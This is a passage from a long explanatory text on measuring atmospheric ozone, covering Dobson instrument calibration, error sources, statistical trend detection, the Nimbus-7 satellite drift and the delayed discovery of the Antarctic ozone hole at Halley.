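|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 305.5 and 325.0 | 1.806 | 0.114 | 1.312 |
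| C | 311.5 and 332.4 | 0.833 | 0.109 | 0.718 |
| D | 317.5 and 339.9 | 0.374 | 0.104 | 0.432 |
| A minus D | | 1.432 | 0.010 | 0.879 |
| C minus D | | 0.459 | 0.005 | 0.285 |

An observer who measures 0.879 for A minus D subtracts 0.020 for air scattering, which leaves 0.859. Dividing this by 1.432 × 2 gives 0.300 atmosphere-centimetres, or 300 DU.

An error of 0.01 in the observer's N makes the ozone column wrong by 0.01 / (1.432 × 2) = 0.0035 atmosphere-centimetres, which is 3.5 DU or just over 1 percent. Because N is a logarithm, this is an error of 2.3 percent in the light ratio, so measuring ozone to 1 percent requires measuring the ratio to about 2 percent. With the sun directly overhead, the path is half as long and the error in ozone is twice as large.

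Komhyr and Evans give a comparison from a March morning in 2004 that shows the benefit of measuring a second wavelength pair. While the sun was high, one standard instrument gave 238 DU from the A pair alone, 271 DU from the D pair alone and 230 DU from the two combined. The single-pair values differ widely, but both correspond to about the same excess in N, roughly 0.02. Subtracting one pair's N value from the other's removed that excess, whether it came from haze or from a fault common to both pairs.

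### Calibration against the sun

The equation requires the light ratio above the atmosphere, which observers cannot measure directly from the ground. They also cannot check the instrument against a known ozone column, because one cannot be kept in a cylinder as carbon dioxide can. According to WMO (2025), the lack of a traceable standard for the ozone instruments was recognised early. Observers use the sun as the reference instead.

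Observers find the ratio above the atmosphere with the Langley method, named after the American astronomer Samuel Langley, who studied the sun's heat from Mount Whitney in the 1880s. If the ozone column stays constant from early morning to noon, the logarithm of the measured ratio changes linearly with the slant path, which shrinks from 3 or more to a little over 1. The observer plots the readings and extends the line to a slant path of zero, where the value gives the ratio with no atmosphere in the way.

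A wrong value makes the ozone column seem to change during the morning when it has not, because the resulting error depends on the slant path. If the value is off by 0.01, the calculated ozone is off by 5.8 DU at a slant path of 1.2 but only 2.3 DU at a slant path of 3. Komhyr and Evans report that on five days in the spring of 1962, instrument no. 72 at Sterling, Virginia, gave an average of 23 DU less ozone near noon than when the sun was low. Assuming that ozone has no regular daily cycle around noon, the correction to N was 0.08. They add that five days are too few for an accurate check, because the weather also changes ozone, and suggest using selected days from a whole year.

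Unlike most stations, Mauna Loa has many mornings that are both clear and steady, because ozone over the tropics changes little from hour to hour and the observatory is above most of the haze. The network therefore relies on careful measurements there with one instrument, Dobson no. 83. Komhyr, Grass and Leonard (1989) report in *Dobson Spectrophotometer 83* that it became the US standard in 1962 and the world standard in 1980, and that nearly all of the roughly 90 Dobson instruments in the network had calibrations traceable to it, directly or indirectly. Staff now recalibrate it on Mauna Loa every other year.

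Regional standard instruments are calibrated against no. 83, and station instruments are calibrated against the regional standards. WMO designated five regional centres for this work, but the Japanese one has closed. Operators bring their instruments to a campaign every four to six years, depending on whose schedule they follow, and set them up beside the standard. The June 2025 campaign at El Arenosillo, Spain, included an Algerian instrument from about 1932 and no. 73, one of the instruments used in the discovery of the ozone hole, which was flown in from Antarctica.

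During a campaign, all the instruments measure the sun at the same minute, using the C, D and A pairs in turn, as the sun's height changes. Staff then compare the values of N. On that March morning in 2004, instrument no. 96 differed from the standard by 0.0077 in N_A − N_D, which made its ozone values about 1.2 percent too low. The handbook's limit is 0.007, or about 1 percent of ozone, so the instrument narrowly failed. After staff applied the average correction, it agreed with the standard to within 0.2 percent except when the sun was low.

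Between campaigns, operators test their instruments with lamps at least once a month. They use a mercury lamp, which emits light at exactly known wavelengths, to check that the slits are still in the right place, and a standard lamp of steady brightness to check whether the balance point has moved. In a worked example by Komhyr and Evans, the A reading falls by 2.4 dial degrees and the D reading by 2.5. Each degree corresponds to about 0.01 in N, so ozone calculated from the A pair alone would be wrong by several DU. The difference between the pairs changes by only 0.001, an error of less than half a DU. Subtracting the pairs therefore protects the record against some kinds of instrument drift as well as haze.

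The campaigns have brought instruments much closer to the standard. WMO reports that in the 1970s and 1980s, instruments quite often arrived more than 10 percent away from it. None has been that far off since the early 1990s, and since 2020 more than 80 percent have arrived within 1 percent, typically after four years in the field.

NOAA puts the long-term precision of no. 83 at better than ±1 percent since 1962, but ozone should recover by only about 1 percent per decade or less. Averaging many stations does not remove an error in no. 83, because the error passes to every station. Only repeated Langley measurements and comparison with independently calibrated instruments can reveal it. Komhyr and Evans therefore warn against adjusting a Dobson instrument to match a different type, or the reverse, because the two could then no longer be used to check each other.

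No. 83 proved useful for checking satellite measurements. *Long-term changes in the total ozone mapping spectrometer* compares no. 83's readings on Mauna Loa in eight summers between 1979 and 1989 with those of the ozone instrument on Nimbus-7. The two changed little relative to each other until about 1983, but the satellite's values had fallen 3 percent relative to no. 83 by 1986 and almost 7 percent by 1989. A comparison with 39 Dobson stations gave a similar result, but those stations' calibration goes back to no. 83, so they are not fully independent evidence. The Langley measurements therefore matter more here than the number of stations.

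### Errors that remain

Even a well-calibrated Dobson instrument gives wrong values in some conditions, and the most systematic error comes from temperature. Ozone absorbs slightly less at these wavelengths when it is colder, but the standard coefficients assume about −44°C everywhere and all year. Gröbner and colleagues (2021) put the effect at about 0.1 percent per degree. At the German observatory of Hohenpeissenberg, this effect made Dobson readings differ from those of newer Brewer instruments by close to zero in summer and up to 2.5 percent in winter.

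If the ozone over Halley is below −78°C, as it can be at the end of winter, the same figure implies that a Dobson instrument reads about 3 percent too low. An error that size cannot explain the loss of a third of the ozone layer, and most of it cancels in comparisons between Octobers because the stratosphere there is cold every spring. It matters more when measuring a trend of 1 percent per decade. Voglmeier and colleagues (2024) show that newer coefficients, combined with actual ozone temperatures, cut the seasonal difference at Hohenpeissenberg to less than 0.5 percent. They expect the same correction to reduce the overall uncertainty of the network's data from 3–4 percent to under 2 percent at most locations. Work on reprocessing the archived data is under way.

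Low sun causes a different problem. The light crosses so much ozone that hardly any of it is left at 305.5 nanometres, and the small amount of stray light of other wavelengths inside the instrument, negligible at noon, becomes a noticeable part of the signal. The short wavelength then seems brighter than it is, and the calculated ozone is too low. Stray light may explain why instrument no. 96, even after correction, read 1.5 percent below the standard at slant paths between 3.2 and 4.

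Observers can switch to the C and D pairs, in which the shorter wavelength of each pair penetrates better, but the combined ozone coefficient drops from 1.432 to 0.459. At a slant path of 4, an error of 0.01 in N then causes an ozone error of 5.4 DU instead of 1.7 DU. Stations at high latitudes must use the C and D pairs for long parts of the year, and they have to work out a conversion factor from the days when both combinations are usable.

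When clouds hide the sun, observers point the instrument straight up and measure scattered light. No simple equation converts these readings to ozone amounts, so observers use charts or formulas based on days when they took both overhead and direct-sun readings. At Moosonee in northern Canada between 1957 and 1959, 95 percent of 177 overhead readings from a clear sky were within 3 percent of the direct-sun value, compared with 76 percent of 136 readings from a cloudy sky.

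Pollution can cause a worse error, a false trend in ozone. Sulphur dioxide absorbs at some of the same wavelengths as ozone, and the instrument cannot distinguish them. If a city cleans up its air over 20 years, a nearby station will record a loss of ozone that never happened. Komhyr and Evans cite a false trend of this kind at Uccle, in Belgium.

People also make mistakes. Technicians have found lenses mounted backwards, wedges loose in their holders, and a part made of ordinary glass, which blocks much of the ultraviolet, instead of quartz. If an observer records the time carelessly while the sun is rising fast, the calculated slant path will be wrong. Reid Basher, whose 1982 review appears in NOAA's *Field Operations and Calibrations*, could not tell how closely stations were following the WMO manual, and thought that routine operation needed the same international effort as calibration.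 A lapse at the South Pole in 1983 produced faulty readings that cast doubt on correct satellite data.

### From separate instruments to a network

Dobson's instruments were in use from the 1920s, and the Swiss series that began in Arosa in 1926 continues in nearby Davos. But there was no common system for three decades, until the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, which also paid for Keeling's analysers. Dobson wrote two handbooks for the Geophysical Year, one on observing and one on adjusting and calibrating the instrument, so operators everywhere could work from the same instructions. Dulguerov and colleagues date the Global Ozone Observing System, intended to standardise ozone measurements worldwide, to 1957.

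According to the Canadian report *Ozone Science*, scientists measured ozone because they hoped to improve weather forecasts, not to protect the ozone layer. Ozone drifts with the air in the lower stratosphere, so its movements show how that air circulates. This is why good ozone data exist for the 1960s and 1970s, before depletion became a major concern. If forecasters had found a better tracer, this baseline record might not exist.

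The World Ozone Data Centre, which opened in Toronto in 1960, stores the network's results. Canada's weather service still runs it, and it now holds ultraviolet measurements as well. Stations also take series of readings around sunrise or sunset to measure how ozone varies with height. They send the centre these raw readings, and it recalculates the whole set whenever the method improves. Stations must also submit the calibration history behind any data they reprocess. Without it, a change of coefficients could leave an artificial step in the record, as it would have at Halley. For the A pair, Komhyr and Evans use a coefficient of 1.762 in the example from 1962, whereas the current value is 1.806, about 2.5 percent higher.

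The stations shared a manual and an archive, but these alone did not make their readings comparable. The central calibration laboratory in Boulder, Colorado, dates only from 1974, and deviations of more than 10 percent persisted into the 1980s. A researcher in 1975 could have obtained data from dozens of stations in a single format without knowing which were accurate.

### The network in 2026

Zhao, Fioletov and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement report*, assessed every ground station they could, in five-year periods from 1940 to 2024. They compared the stations' daily ozone values with those from about 20 satellite data sets and four reanalyses, which reconstruct past atmospheric conditions by combining a computer model with observations. For each station they calculated the average difference, how much the difference scattered from day to day and month to month, how it varied with the seasons,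 and how far its yearly average moved.

Annual ozone averages from ground stations generally agree with those from satellites and reanalyses to within 2 percent. In recent years, the Dobson and Brewer networks have agreed with each other to within 1 percent. In most five-year periods, fewer than 20 percent of stations had data whose reliability Zhao and colleagues could not confirm.

A station that departs from every benchmark probably has a fault, but the comparison can also reveal errors in a benchmark. In the mid-2000s, all the ground networks appeared to shift by about 2 percent relative to one reanalysis. Different kinds of instrument were very unlikely to have all gone wrong at once, so the reanalysis was the likelier source of the shift, and it had just switched to different satellites.

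Agreement within 2 percent is weaker evidence than it looks. An anonymous referee of *Measurement report* pointed out that satellite teams often correct their data using ground measurements, so good agreement is not very surprising. One of the four reanalyses used Dobson readings directly as input for the years before 1979, so it matches them almost perfectly. In their *Reply to Referee #2* (2026), Zhao and colleagues said that they trust the ground networks more than the satellites, and use the satellites only to identify stations that perform worse than the rest.

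Their thresholds are useful for identifying stations to check, but they don't measure quality in absolute terms. A result counts as suspect if it is more extreme than about 90 percent of results from the same network, so some stations will always fail, however good the network is. For the same reason, a slow error common to all Dobson instruments would not be flagged. The thresholds are also the same at all latitudes, so polar stations, where ozone varies more and the sun is low, fail more often than the quality of their data warrants.

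The assessment covers six types of instrument. Brewer instruments, which date from the 1980s, work on similar principles to Dobson's but run automatically. Filter instruments are simpler and less accurate, and most of the remaining ones are in Russia. One type analyses infrared sunlight, and another analyses light scattered from the sky overhead. Pandora, the newest, is a compact automatic instrument that many owners bought to study air pollution. The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the stations' average differences from satellite measurements since 1978.

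| Instrument | Sites at the earlier peak | Recent sites | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dobson | 76 (1985–1994) | 51 | 2.04% |
| Brewer | still growing | 87 | 1.97% |
| Filter | 52 (about the same time) | 20 | 2.63% |
| Infrared | none given | 22 | 2.15% |
| Scattered light | none given | 17 | 2.77% |
| Pandora | still growing | 138 | 1.83% |

Dulguerov and colleagues give similar totals of more than 50 Dobson and 85 Brewer instruments in 55 countries. Coverage remains sparse in Africa and parts of South America.

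The loss of a third of the Dobson sites matters more than the totals suggest, because a new Brewer or Pandora site may measure today's ozone just as well but has no readings from before the ozone hole. Zhao and colleagues doubt whether many Pandora sites will last for decades, since university instruments typically stop running when the researchers in charge of them retire, although their *Reply to Referee #1* (2026) puts the universities' share at only 17 percent. The remaining Dobson instruments are ageing, and nobody makes them any more. Replacing one without breaking the record requires running the old and new instruments side by side long enough to measure the difference between them. The Swiss made a comparison like this when they moved their instruments from Arosa to Davos, and found that the move changed the readings by less than 0.5 percent.

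## Telling a trend from noise and drift

Any long ozone record mixes the trend with natural variation in the atmosphere and drift in the instrument. If the record is long enough, statistics can separate the trend from natural variation, but detecting drift requires comparison with a second, independently calibrated instrument.

### Separating the trend from natural variation

Natural variation in ozone is much larger than most trends of interest. Rowland, Angell and colleagues report in *Trends in Total Column Ozone Measurements* that long-term monthly averages at Arosa range from about 280 DU in autumn to about 380 DU in spring. A winter month typically differs from its long-term average by about 25 DU, and a summer month by about 10 DU. A loss of 1 percent in ten years would be only 3 DU.

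Researchers therefore use regression, a method that treats each reading as the sum of several influences. For monthly ozone values the sum looks roughly like this:

ozone = average + season + a × wind + b × sunspots + ω × time + noise

The wind in this sum blows in the stratosphere above the equator. It switches between easterly and westerly in a cycle of about 26 months, and ozone varies with it over much of the world. Sunspots indicate the sun's activity, which rises and falls over about 11 years and affects how much ozone forms. Researchers know the wind and the sunspot count for each month, so a computer can search for the values of a, b and ω that leave the least unexplained noise. The value of ω is the trend, in Dobson units a year.

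Rowland and colleagues applied a model of this kind to northern Dobson stations for 1965 to 1986. Between 53° and 64° north, 150 extra sunspots were associated with about 6 DU more ozone, and a change of 40 metres a second in the wind with about 6 DU less. After allowing for both, they found that ozone from December to March had fallen by 6.2 percent since 1969, while summer ozone had hardly changed. They could see this difference because they gave each calendar month its own trend. A single year-round trend gives little weight to the noisy winter months, when the loss was largest. For data going back to 1957, they added a term for atmospheric nuclear tests, which produced nitrogen oxides that destroy ozone.

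Regression separates influences well only when they follow different courses over time. In the winter of 1982–83, ozone was unusually low over the northern hemisphere. The Mexican volcano El Chichón had erupted a few months earlier, a very strong El Niño was under way, and the equatorial wind was in its westerly phase. Nobody can divide the loss among these causes from one winter's data. Rowland and colleagues showed, however, that this episode was not the main reason for the long-term decline, because the winter losses were already visible in the data up to 1981.

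Steady drift is the extreme case because it has the same shape as a steady trend. If ozone changes by ω a year and the instrument's error changes by d a year, the regression estimates only their sum, ω + d.

### How many years it takes to detect a trend

Even with a perfect instrument, natural variation can hide a small trend for decades. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, give a formula for n, the number of years of monthly data that researchers need:

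n = [ (3.3 × σ / ω) × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) ]^(2/3)

The noise σ is the standard deviation of the monthly values, in percent, after removing the seasonal cycle. The trend ω is the magnitude of the change in percent per year. The autocorrelation φ measures how much of one month's deviation carries over into the next. It is 0 if the months are independent and close to 1 if deviations last a long time.

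If the months are independent, the uncertainty of the estimated trend is σ / n^(3/2). Doubling the length of the record makes the estimate 2.8 times as precise, because there are more readings and they span a longer time. Researchers commonly accept a trend as real if it is at least twice its uncertainty. Since the estimate varies by chance, the true trend has to be about 3.3 times the uncertainty to have a 90 percent chance of passing that test. Setting ω equal to 3.3 times the uncertainty and solving for n gives the formula apart from its square root, which allows for autocorrelation, the tendency of high or low months to come in runs that resemble trends.

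Suppose the noise is 4 percent, the autocorrelation is 0.3, and ozone is falling by 1 percent a decade, or 0.1 percent a year. Then

3.3 × 4 / 0.1 = 132

√(1.3 / 0.7) = 1.363

n = (132 × 1.363)^(2/3) = 179.9^(2/3) ≈ 32 years

Before 1985, scientists expected a loss of about 1 percent a decade. If that loss had begun in 1970, they could not have reliably detected it at a single station with this much noise before about 2002. A loss of 5 percent a decade would take only about 11 years to detect.

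The table gives the detection times that Weatherhead and colleagues calculated for a trend of 1 percent a decade.

| Noise | Autocorrelation 0 | Autocorrelation 0.3 | Autocorrelation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 16.3 years | 20.0 years | 25.7 years |
| 4% | 25.9 years | 31.8 years | 40.9 years |
| 10% | 47.8 years | 58.6 years | 75.6 years |

Someone who ignored the autocorrelation in the example would expect to be able to detect a trend six years too early. They would also understate the uncertainty of any trend they found, and might report one that did not exist.

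These detection times are uncertain, mainly because it takes years of data to estimate the autocorrelation well. For the Japanese station at Tateno, the formula gives about 14 years to detect a trend of 3 percent a decade. If planners had only two years of data to estimate the autocorrelation, the true figure could be anywhere between 9 and 20 years. With five years, the range would be about 11 to 17.

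The formula can also help decide where to measure. Weatherhead and colleagues used past ozone losses to work out how much ultraviolet radiation at the ground should change at 14 American sites. Detecting the expected change would take about 26 years in Detroit and 97 years on Mauna Loa, where ozone has changed very little. Mauna Loa is therefore a poor place to look for this change, though it is excellent for measuring carbon dioxide and calibrating Dobson instruments.

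Real records also contain sudden steps, for example where a station has replaced an instrument. Analysts can correct for a step of known size, but if they know only its date, they have to estimate its size from the same data they are using to find the trend. A step of unknown size halfway through effectively cuts the record in two, and the average of the two halves' trend estimates is only half as precise as an estimate from an unbroken record. In the example, the detection time would rise from about 32 years to about 50. Running the old and new instruments together for a while avoids most of this loss, because it provides a separate measurement of the step.

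An unnoticed upward step of 2 percent halfway through a 32-year record would add a false upward trend of about 0.9 percent a decade, almost enough to hide the whole ozone loss. At Huancayo in Peru, ozone appeared to fall by about 1.1 Dobson units (DU) a year between 1978 and 1992. When Weatherhead and colleagues allowed for a step in November 1982, they found a sudden drop of 11 DU and almost no trend before or after it. Their calculation cannot show whether the ozone itself dropped or the instrument's readings shifted.

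### A false loss in the satellite record

In 1985, the year the Antarctic ozone hole was reported, there was also a report of large ozone losses over the whole globe. It used data from NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, which showed ozone falling by about 1 percent a year since 1979, roughly ten times the expected rate. The Dobson network showed a smaller loss. In October 1986 NASA and several partner organisations set up the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists, to find out which record was right. Watson, Albritton and colleagues explain in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the panel's 1988 report, that the panel reanalysed nearly all the data instead of just reviewing the published papers.

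The two ozone instruments on Nimbus-7 measured the ultraviolet sunlight that the atmosphere scatters back into space. When there is more ozone, less light returns at the wavelengths ozone absorbs. To calculate the fraction that returned, the instruments also had to measure the incoming sunlight, which is much brighter. For this measurement, a motor moved a roughened aluminium plate, called the diffuser, into position to scatter sunlight into the instruments at a suitable brightness.

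With this design, a loss of sensitivity in the instrument would lower both measurements by the same proportion and leave the fraction unchanged, much as Keeling's reference gas cancelled drift in his analyser. But the diffuser was in the light path for only one of the two measurements, so changes in the diffuser did not cancel.

In *Spacecraft Instrument Calibration and Stability*, Gille, Feldman and colleagues describe how such a surface degrades. Spacecraft materials such as insulation and coatings give off vapours that settle on the surface, and ultraviolet light turns the deposit into a permanent film. The diffuser on an earlier satellite was always exposed and quickly lost reflectivity, so the Nimbus-7 diffuser stayed inside the instrument except during the solar measurement, usually once a day. The designers seem to have believed that the remaining degradation would be negligible, and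 they included no way to measure it in orbit.

After eight years, one instrument's response to sunlight had fallen by about half at the shortest wavelengths. It fell fastest during four periods when operators used the diffuser on all 14 orbits a day, which is strong evidence that exposure to the sun caused much of the damage. But some of the decline could have come from the rest of the instrument, and the data did not show how much.

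NASA's data processing team had to estimate the diffuser's share, because the calculation depends on it:

fraction returned = (light from the Earth / light from the sun) × remaining reflectivity of the diffuser

Suppose the diffuser has kept 90 percent of its original reflectivity but the team assumes 92 percent. The calculated fraction will be about 2 percent too high, as if the air had absorbed less light, so ozone will seem to have fallen. The team compared several wavelengths, which would have cancelled the error if it had been equal at all of them, but the film reduced the diffuser's reflectivity most at short wavelengths.

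Rowland and colleagues describe how Dobson instruments revealed the satellite's drift. Relative to 41 Dobson stations, the satellite's ozone values fell by about 0.25 percent a year until mid-1982, then by 0.51 percent a year until October 1985. A drift relative to one station could come from either instrument, but a drift relative to all 41 is much more likely to come from the satellite. The summer comparisons with Dobson no. 83 on Mauna Loa gave a similar result, a drift of 3.4 percent by 1987.

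They then considered other explanations. The satellite detects only about half of the ozone near the ground, so a large increase there could have made its readings fall relative to the Dobson instrument's. The increase would have had to be about 20 DU, but balloon measurements near Mauna Loa showed a slight decrease. One of the two satellite instruments had developed a fault in a rotating part, but the other did not have this fault at the time. The two agreed to within half a percent, and the only component they shared was the diffuser.

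Stations were supposed to correct their old Dobson data after each recalibration, but few did. At Belsk in Poland, the published data showed ozone rising by 0.68 DU a year. After the staff corrected the daily readings, the record showed a fall of 0.40 DU a year. In India, New Delhi read about 15 DU lower than Varanasi until the mid-1970s and about 15 DU higher afterwards, which suggests a large calibration change at one or both stations.

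For most stations, the panel could not repeat the work done at Belsk, so it used a faster method. It compared each station with its neighbours, with stratospheric temperatures and with the satellite to find suspicious periods, then looked in the station's calibration records for the size of the correction. Checking the stations and the satellite against each other was not circular, because the panel used the satellite only to locate abrupt jumps in one station's data, and used the stations to measure a slow drift common to all the comparisons.

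The faster method still required judging when each error arose. For the four periods between recalibrations at Belsk, the panel tried every combination of sudden steps and gradual changes, which gave trends from −0.47 to +0.11 DU a year. Assuming steps throughout gave −0.47, close to the staff's result, and every combination came closer to that result than the uncorrected data did. This supports assuming steps, but the test covered only one station.

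After adjusting the satellite data to match the ground stations, the panel found that ozone between 53° south and 53° north had fallen by 2 to 3 percent from October 1978 to October 1985. At the rate in the earlier report, the loss would have been about 7 percent. Part of the corrected loss was due to the sun rather than CFCs, since the sun had gone from the maximum of its cycle to the minimum over the same seven years. Models predicted that this change would reduce ozone by 0.7 to 2 percent.

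The Dobson record was better for separating the sun's effect because it covered more than one solar cycle. After allowing for the sun and the equatorial wind, the panel found a loss of 1.7 to 3.0 percent between 1969 and 1986 at latitudes from 30° to 64° north. The winter loss of 2.3 to 6.2 percent was larger on average than the 0.8 to 2.0 percent that most models predicted. The satellite data had therefore greatly overstated a real loss, while most models had understated it in winter. The Antarctic ozone hole was not in doubt, because more than half the ozone column had disappeared there and a drift of 3.4 percent made little difference.

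### Detecting recovery

The detection formula does not depend on the sign of the trend, so it also applies to recovery. Recovery is harder to detect than the Antarctic loss was, because ozone-depleting substances leave the atmosphere much more slowly than they built up. Researchers also have to show that the decline in these substances is causing the recovery, because rising greenhouse gases also increase ozone in the upper stratosphere by cooling it, which slows some of the reactions that destroy ozone.

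Wang, Solomon and colleagues address both problems in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (*Nature*, 2025) with a method from climate research. They look for a pattern of trends across months and altitudes in the stratosphere, rather than a trend in one number. Each cause should leave its own pattern, or fingerprint. With fewer ozone-depleting substances, for instance, less active chlorine forms on the polar clouds, so ozone should increase in the lower stratosphere at the time of year when those clouds contribute to ozone loss.

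Wang and colleagues derived the fingerprints from simulations. They ran one climate model ten times with changes in both greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting substances, ten times with changes in greenhouse gases only, and ten times with changes in ozone-depleting substances only. The runs in each group differ only in their simulated weather, so the group's average shows the effect of the gases, and each run's departure from that average shows the effect of natural variation. The team also used 19 simulations from a range of models.

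The observations came from a satellite instrument that has measured ozone at different heights since 2005. Wang and colleagues calculated how closely the observed pattern of trends matched the fingerprint, and how closely patterns of simulated natural variation matched it by chance. The signal-to-noise ratio is the first measure divided by the second. They repeated the calculation for increasingly long stretches of data, and the match generally became clearer. The match was stronger for the fingerprint of ozone-depleting substances alone than for that of greenhouse gases alone.

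According to MIT News, the match was strongest in 2018, when the team could say with 95 percent confidence that the recovery was due mainly to the reduction in ozone-depleting substances. Solomon summarized the result as "with 95 percent confidence, it is recovering". The figure means that natural variation, as the models simulate it, would rarely produce so close a match. It does not mean that the hole has a 95 percent probability of closing on schedule, and the abstract in *Nature* reports only "the beginning of Antarctic ozone recovery".

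Although the data run to 2023, the years after 2018 did not strengthen the match. Wang and colleagues say the Australian wildfires of 2020 and the Hunga volcano's eruption in 2022 contributed to a decrease in October ozone in the middle stratosphere. They argue that October is a poor month to look for recovery, because the expected signal is small, the noise is large and the polar vortex is unstable. They averaged ozone between 66° and 82° south, and in later years more of that band lay inside the vortex, so part of the apparent October loss comes from a change in the air they were measuring.

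Wang and colleagues found that ozone-depleting substances make Antarctic ozone more variable in spring. Simulations of the years before the ozone hole would therefore underestimate the noise and give too much confidence in a trend, so the team estimated the noise under present conditions instead. But they still relied on models to simulate both the fingerprint and the noise accurately.

Fingerprinting gives some protection against drift, because a slow change in the instrument should affect all months about equally, while the fingerprint differs from month to month. Outside checks are still needed. The international ozone trend project LOTUS, for example, has estimated the drift of eight satellite records by comparing them with measurements from ozone sensors on balloons.

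### The ozone holes of 2025 and 2026

The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, a year after one of the smallest since 1992. It reached 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, about 90 percent of the record set in September 2000, according to NOAA (2026). NOAA averaged the hole's size from 7 September to 13 October, so the Ozone Secretariat's end date of 31 October for the same average is probably a mistake. NOAA and NASA scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century, although comparing only these two years would suggest that it was rapidly getting worse.

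A single year has little effect on a long trend. Take 27 yearly values, from 2000 to 2026, and suppose the last lies 5 million square kilometres above the trend line. Including it raises the slope by about 0.4 million square kilometres a decade. If the 2025 value lies the same distance below the line, the two together raise the slope by only 0.03 million square kilometres a decade.

The polar vortex that enlarged the 2026 hole was strong because large-scale waves rising from the lower atmosphere, which usually disturb it, were unusually weak in August and September. Its strongest winds therefore stayed several degrees of latitude further from the South Pole than usual, and a larger area of air became cold enough for rapid ozone loss.

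Weather could be blamed for any bad year, so it matters that scientists can check this explanation without ozone data, by measuring the winds and waves. Although the hole was large, NOAA also reports that the depletion was less severe than in the record years one or two decades ago. The ozone column over the South Pole still fell to 105 DU on 17 October. Paul Newman, the longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if ozone-depleting substances had still been at their 2000 level.

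The case for recovery also rests on measurements of ozone-depleting substances. A renewed rise in these substances would count against it, and so would a decade of large ozone holes without unusual weather.

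## Why the Antarctic ozone hole was found late

By October 1983, instruments at Halley, at the Japanese station Syowa and on NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite had all recorded very low spring ozone over Antarctica. The first widely read report of the loss appeared in May 1985, about nine years after the decline began.

### The loss that scientists expected

Before 1985, models predicted that CFCs would first destroy ozone about 40 kilometres up. Natural variation in ozone is relatively small there, so a change would also be easiest to detect at that height. But that part of the atmosphere holds little ozone, so scientists expected the total column to shrink by only about 1 percent a decade, as Bhartia and McPeters explain. The loss over Antarctica occurred much lower in the atmosphere. Komhyr, Oltmans and Grass, in *Atmospheric ozone at South Pole, Antarctica, in 1986*, describe balloon measurements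 in which ozone fell abruptly between 20 September and 15 October, mostly at heights of 12 to 21 kilometres.

The British group had also chosen the wrong season to look for a trend. Antarctic ozone loss was concentrated in spring, but the group favored the southern autumn. Joseph Farman, who led its ozone work, had found with a colleague that ozone over the British stations varied least from day to day around February and March, and less noise allows earlier detection if the trend is the same all year. Farman also distrusted October values because they depend on when the polar vortex breaks up, which changes from year to year. Jonathan Shanklin, who processed the readings, recalled in an interview, Norton's *Jon Shanklin* (1999), that the group expected to wait 50 or 100 years for a significant change. Farman's *Ozone measurements at British Antarctic Survey stations* (1977) had found only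 small long-term trends, which was probably correct for the years it covered.

Specialists also knew that spring ozone over Antarctica was naturally low. In 1956 the first monthly telegrams from Halley gave September and October values about 150 DU below what Dobson expected from Spitsbergen in the Arctic, allowing for the six-month difference in season. Dobson and his colleagues assumed the observer had made a large mistake or the instrument had developed a fault. In November the values jumped to the expected level. They accepted the readings only when the same thing happened a year later, according to a passage from Dobson that the British Antarctic Survey reprints. Ozone stays low until the vortex breaks up late in the Antarctic spring.

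October ozone at Halley was about 300 DU in 1956, and the ozone hole is the later fall to about half of that. People still wrongly cite this episode as proof that the hole existed in 1956 and that CFCs cannot have caused it.

### Halley's backlog

Halley's observers wrote their readings on paper sheets. The full details usually took more than a year to reach Cambridge by ship, as Shanklin explained in a comment on *What did NASA know?*, a 2017 blog post by the NASA climate scientist Gavin Schmidt. Converting one reading into an ozone amount with log tables and a slide rule took about 10 minutes, and the observers made up to a dozen readings a day. The British Antarctic Survey had published the values up to 1972 but lacked the staff to keep up with the later ones.

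Shanklin joined in 1977. Two colleagues typed the sheets into a computer, and he wrote programs to check and convert the readings. Observers had sometimes written down the station's local time instead of universal time, or recorded the wrong type of observation. Some had swapped digits, writing 1011 instead of 1101. Shanklin identified this cause of errors only about 30 years later, according to his essay for the National Library of Scotland, *The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole*. He corrected a reading if one mistake would explain it, or two if he was certain of both. He deleted it if the explanation required three.

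Shanklin came across the ozone loss while preparing for an open day. Newspapers had reported fears that spray cans and exhaust from the supersonic airliner Concorde might damage the ozone layer. Shanklin thought this unlikely and planned to reassure visitors by showing that the latest values matched those from a decade earlier, but the October values were lower. He has dated the open day anywhere from the late 1970s to 1983, so it is unclear exactly when the group first had reason to worry. Farman replied that one low October could be chance, and a second did not convince him either.

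It was reasonable to suspect an instrument fault, and the group could test for one. The British Antarctic Survey's *Metadata about the BAS ozone data* lists Dobson no. 123 as starting work at Halley on 24 December 1981 and no. 31, which had been there since 1968, as finishing on 23 January 1982. Shanklin ran the two side by side for two weeks. The hut had room for only one, so he put the new instrument outside on the snow at about −12°C, far colder than the temperatures at which its makers had calibrated it. Its prisms were fused quartz, which responds to temperature in the opposite direction from natural quartz and twice as strongly, and the makers' temperature correction was wrong for the D pair of wavelengths. After Shanklin worked out a new correction using skylight, the two instruments agreed.

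The seasonal pattern was further evidence against a fault, because an instrument that read too low in October should also read too low in March. Monthly tests with standard lamps showed no seasonal change in the instrument, and the observers changed every two years, which made a systematic human error less likely.

Shanklin worked backwards through the backlog of sheets, then plotted the lowest ozone value of each spring. In November 1984 he gave his superiors a draft paper. Farman thought that a paper in *Nature* had to explain the loss as well as report it, so he looked for a chemical mechanism. Brian Gardiner, the third member of the group, saw more urgency and pressed him to publish. *Joseph Farman 1930–2013* (2013), an obituary whose author had interviewed Farman, also mentions that the team hesitated. They submitted the paper around Christmas.

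### Two letters to the United States

On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to Harry Bloxom at NASA's Wallops Island centre in Virginia. He reported ozone values of around 200 DU at Halley and asked whether satellite data could confirm them and whether the eruption of El Chichón might be the cause. Harvey Needleman, who ran the balloon projects there, answered on 29 November that he had passed the letter to Alfred Holland, a colleague who measured ozone. Wallops used balloons, rockets and ground instruments, while NASA's Goddard centre in Maryland managed the satellite instruments. Bhartia and McPeters found no record that Holland contacted anyone at Goddard.

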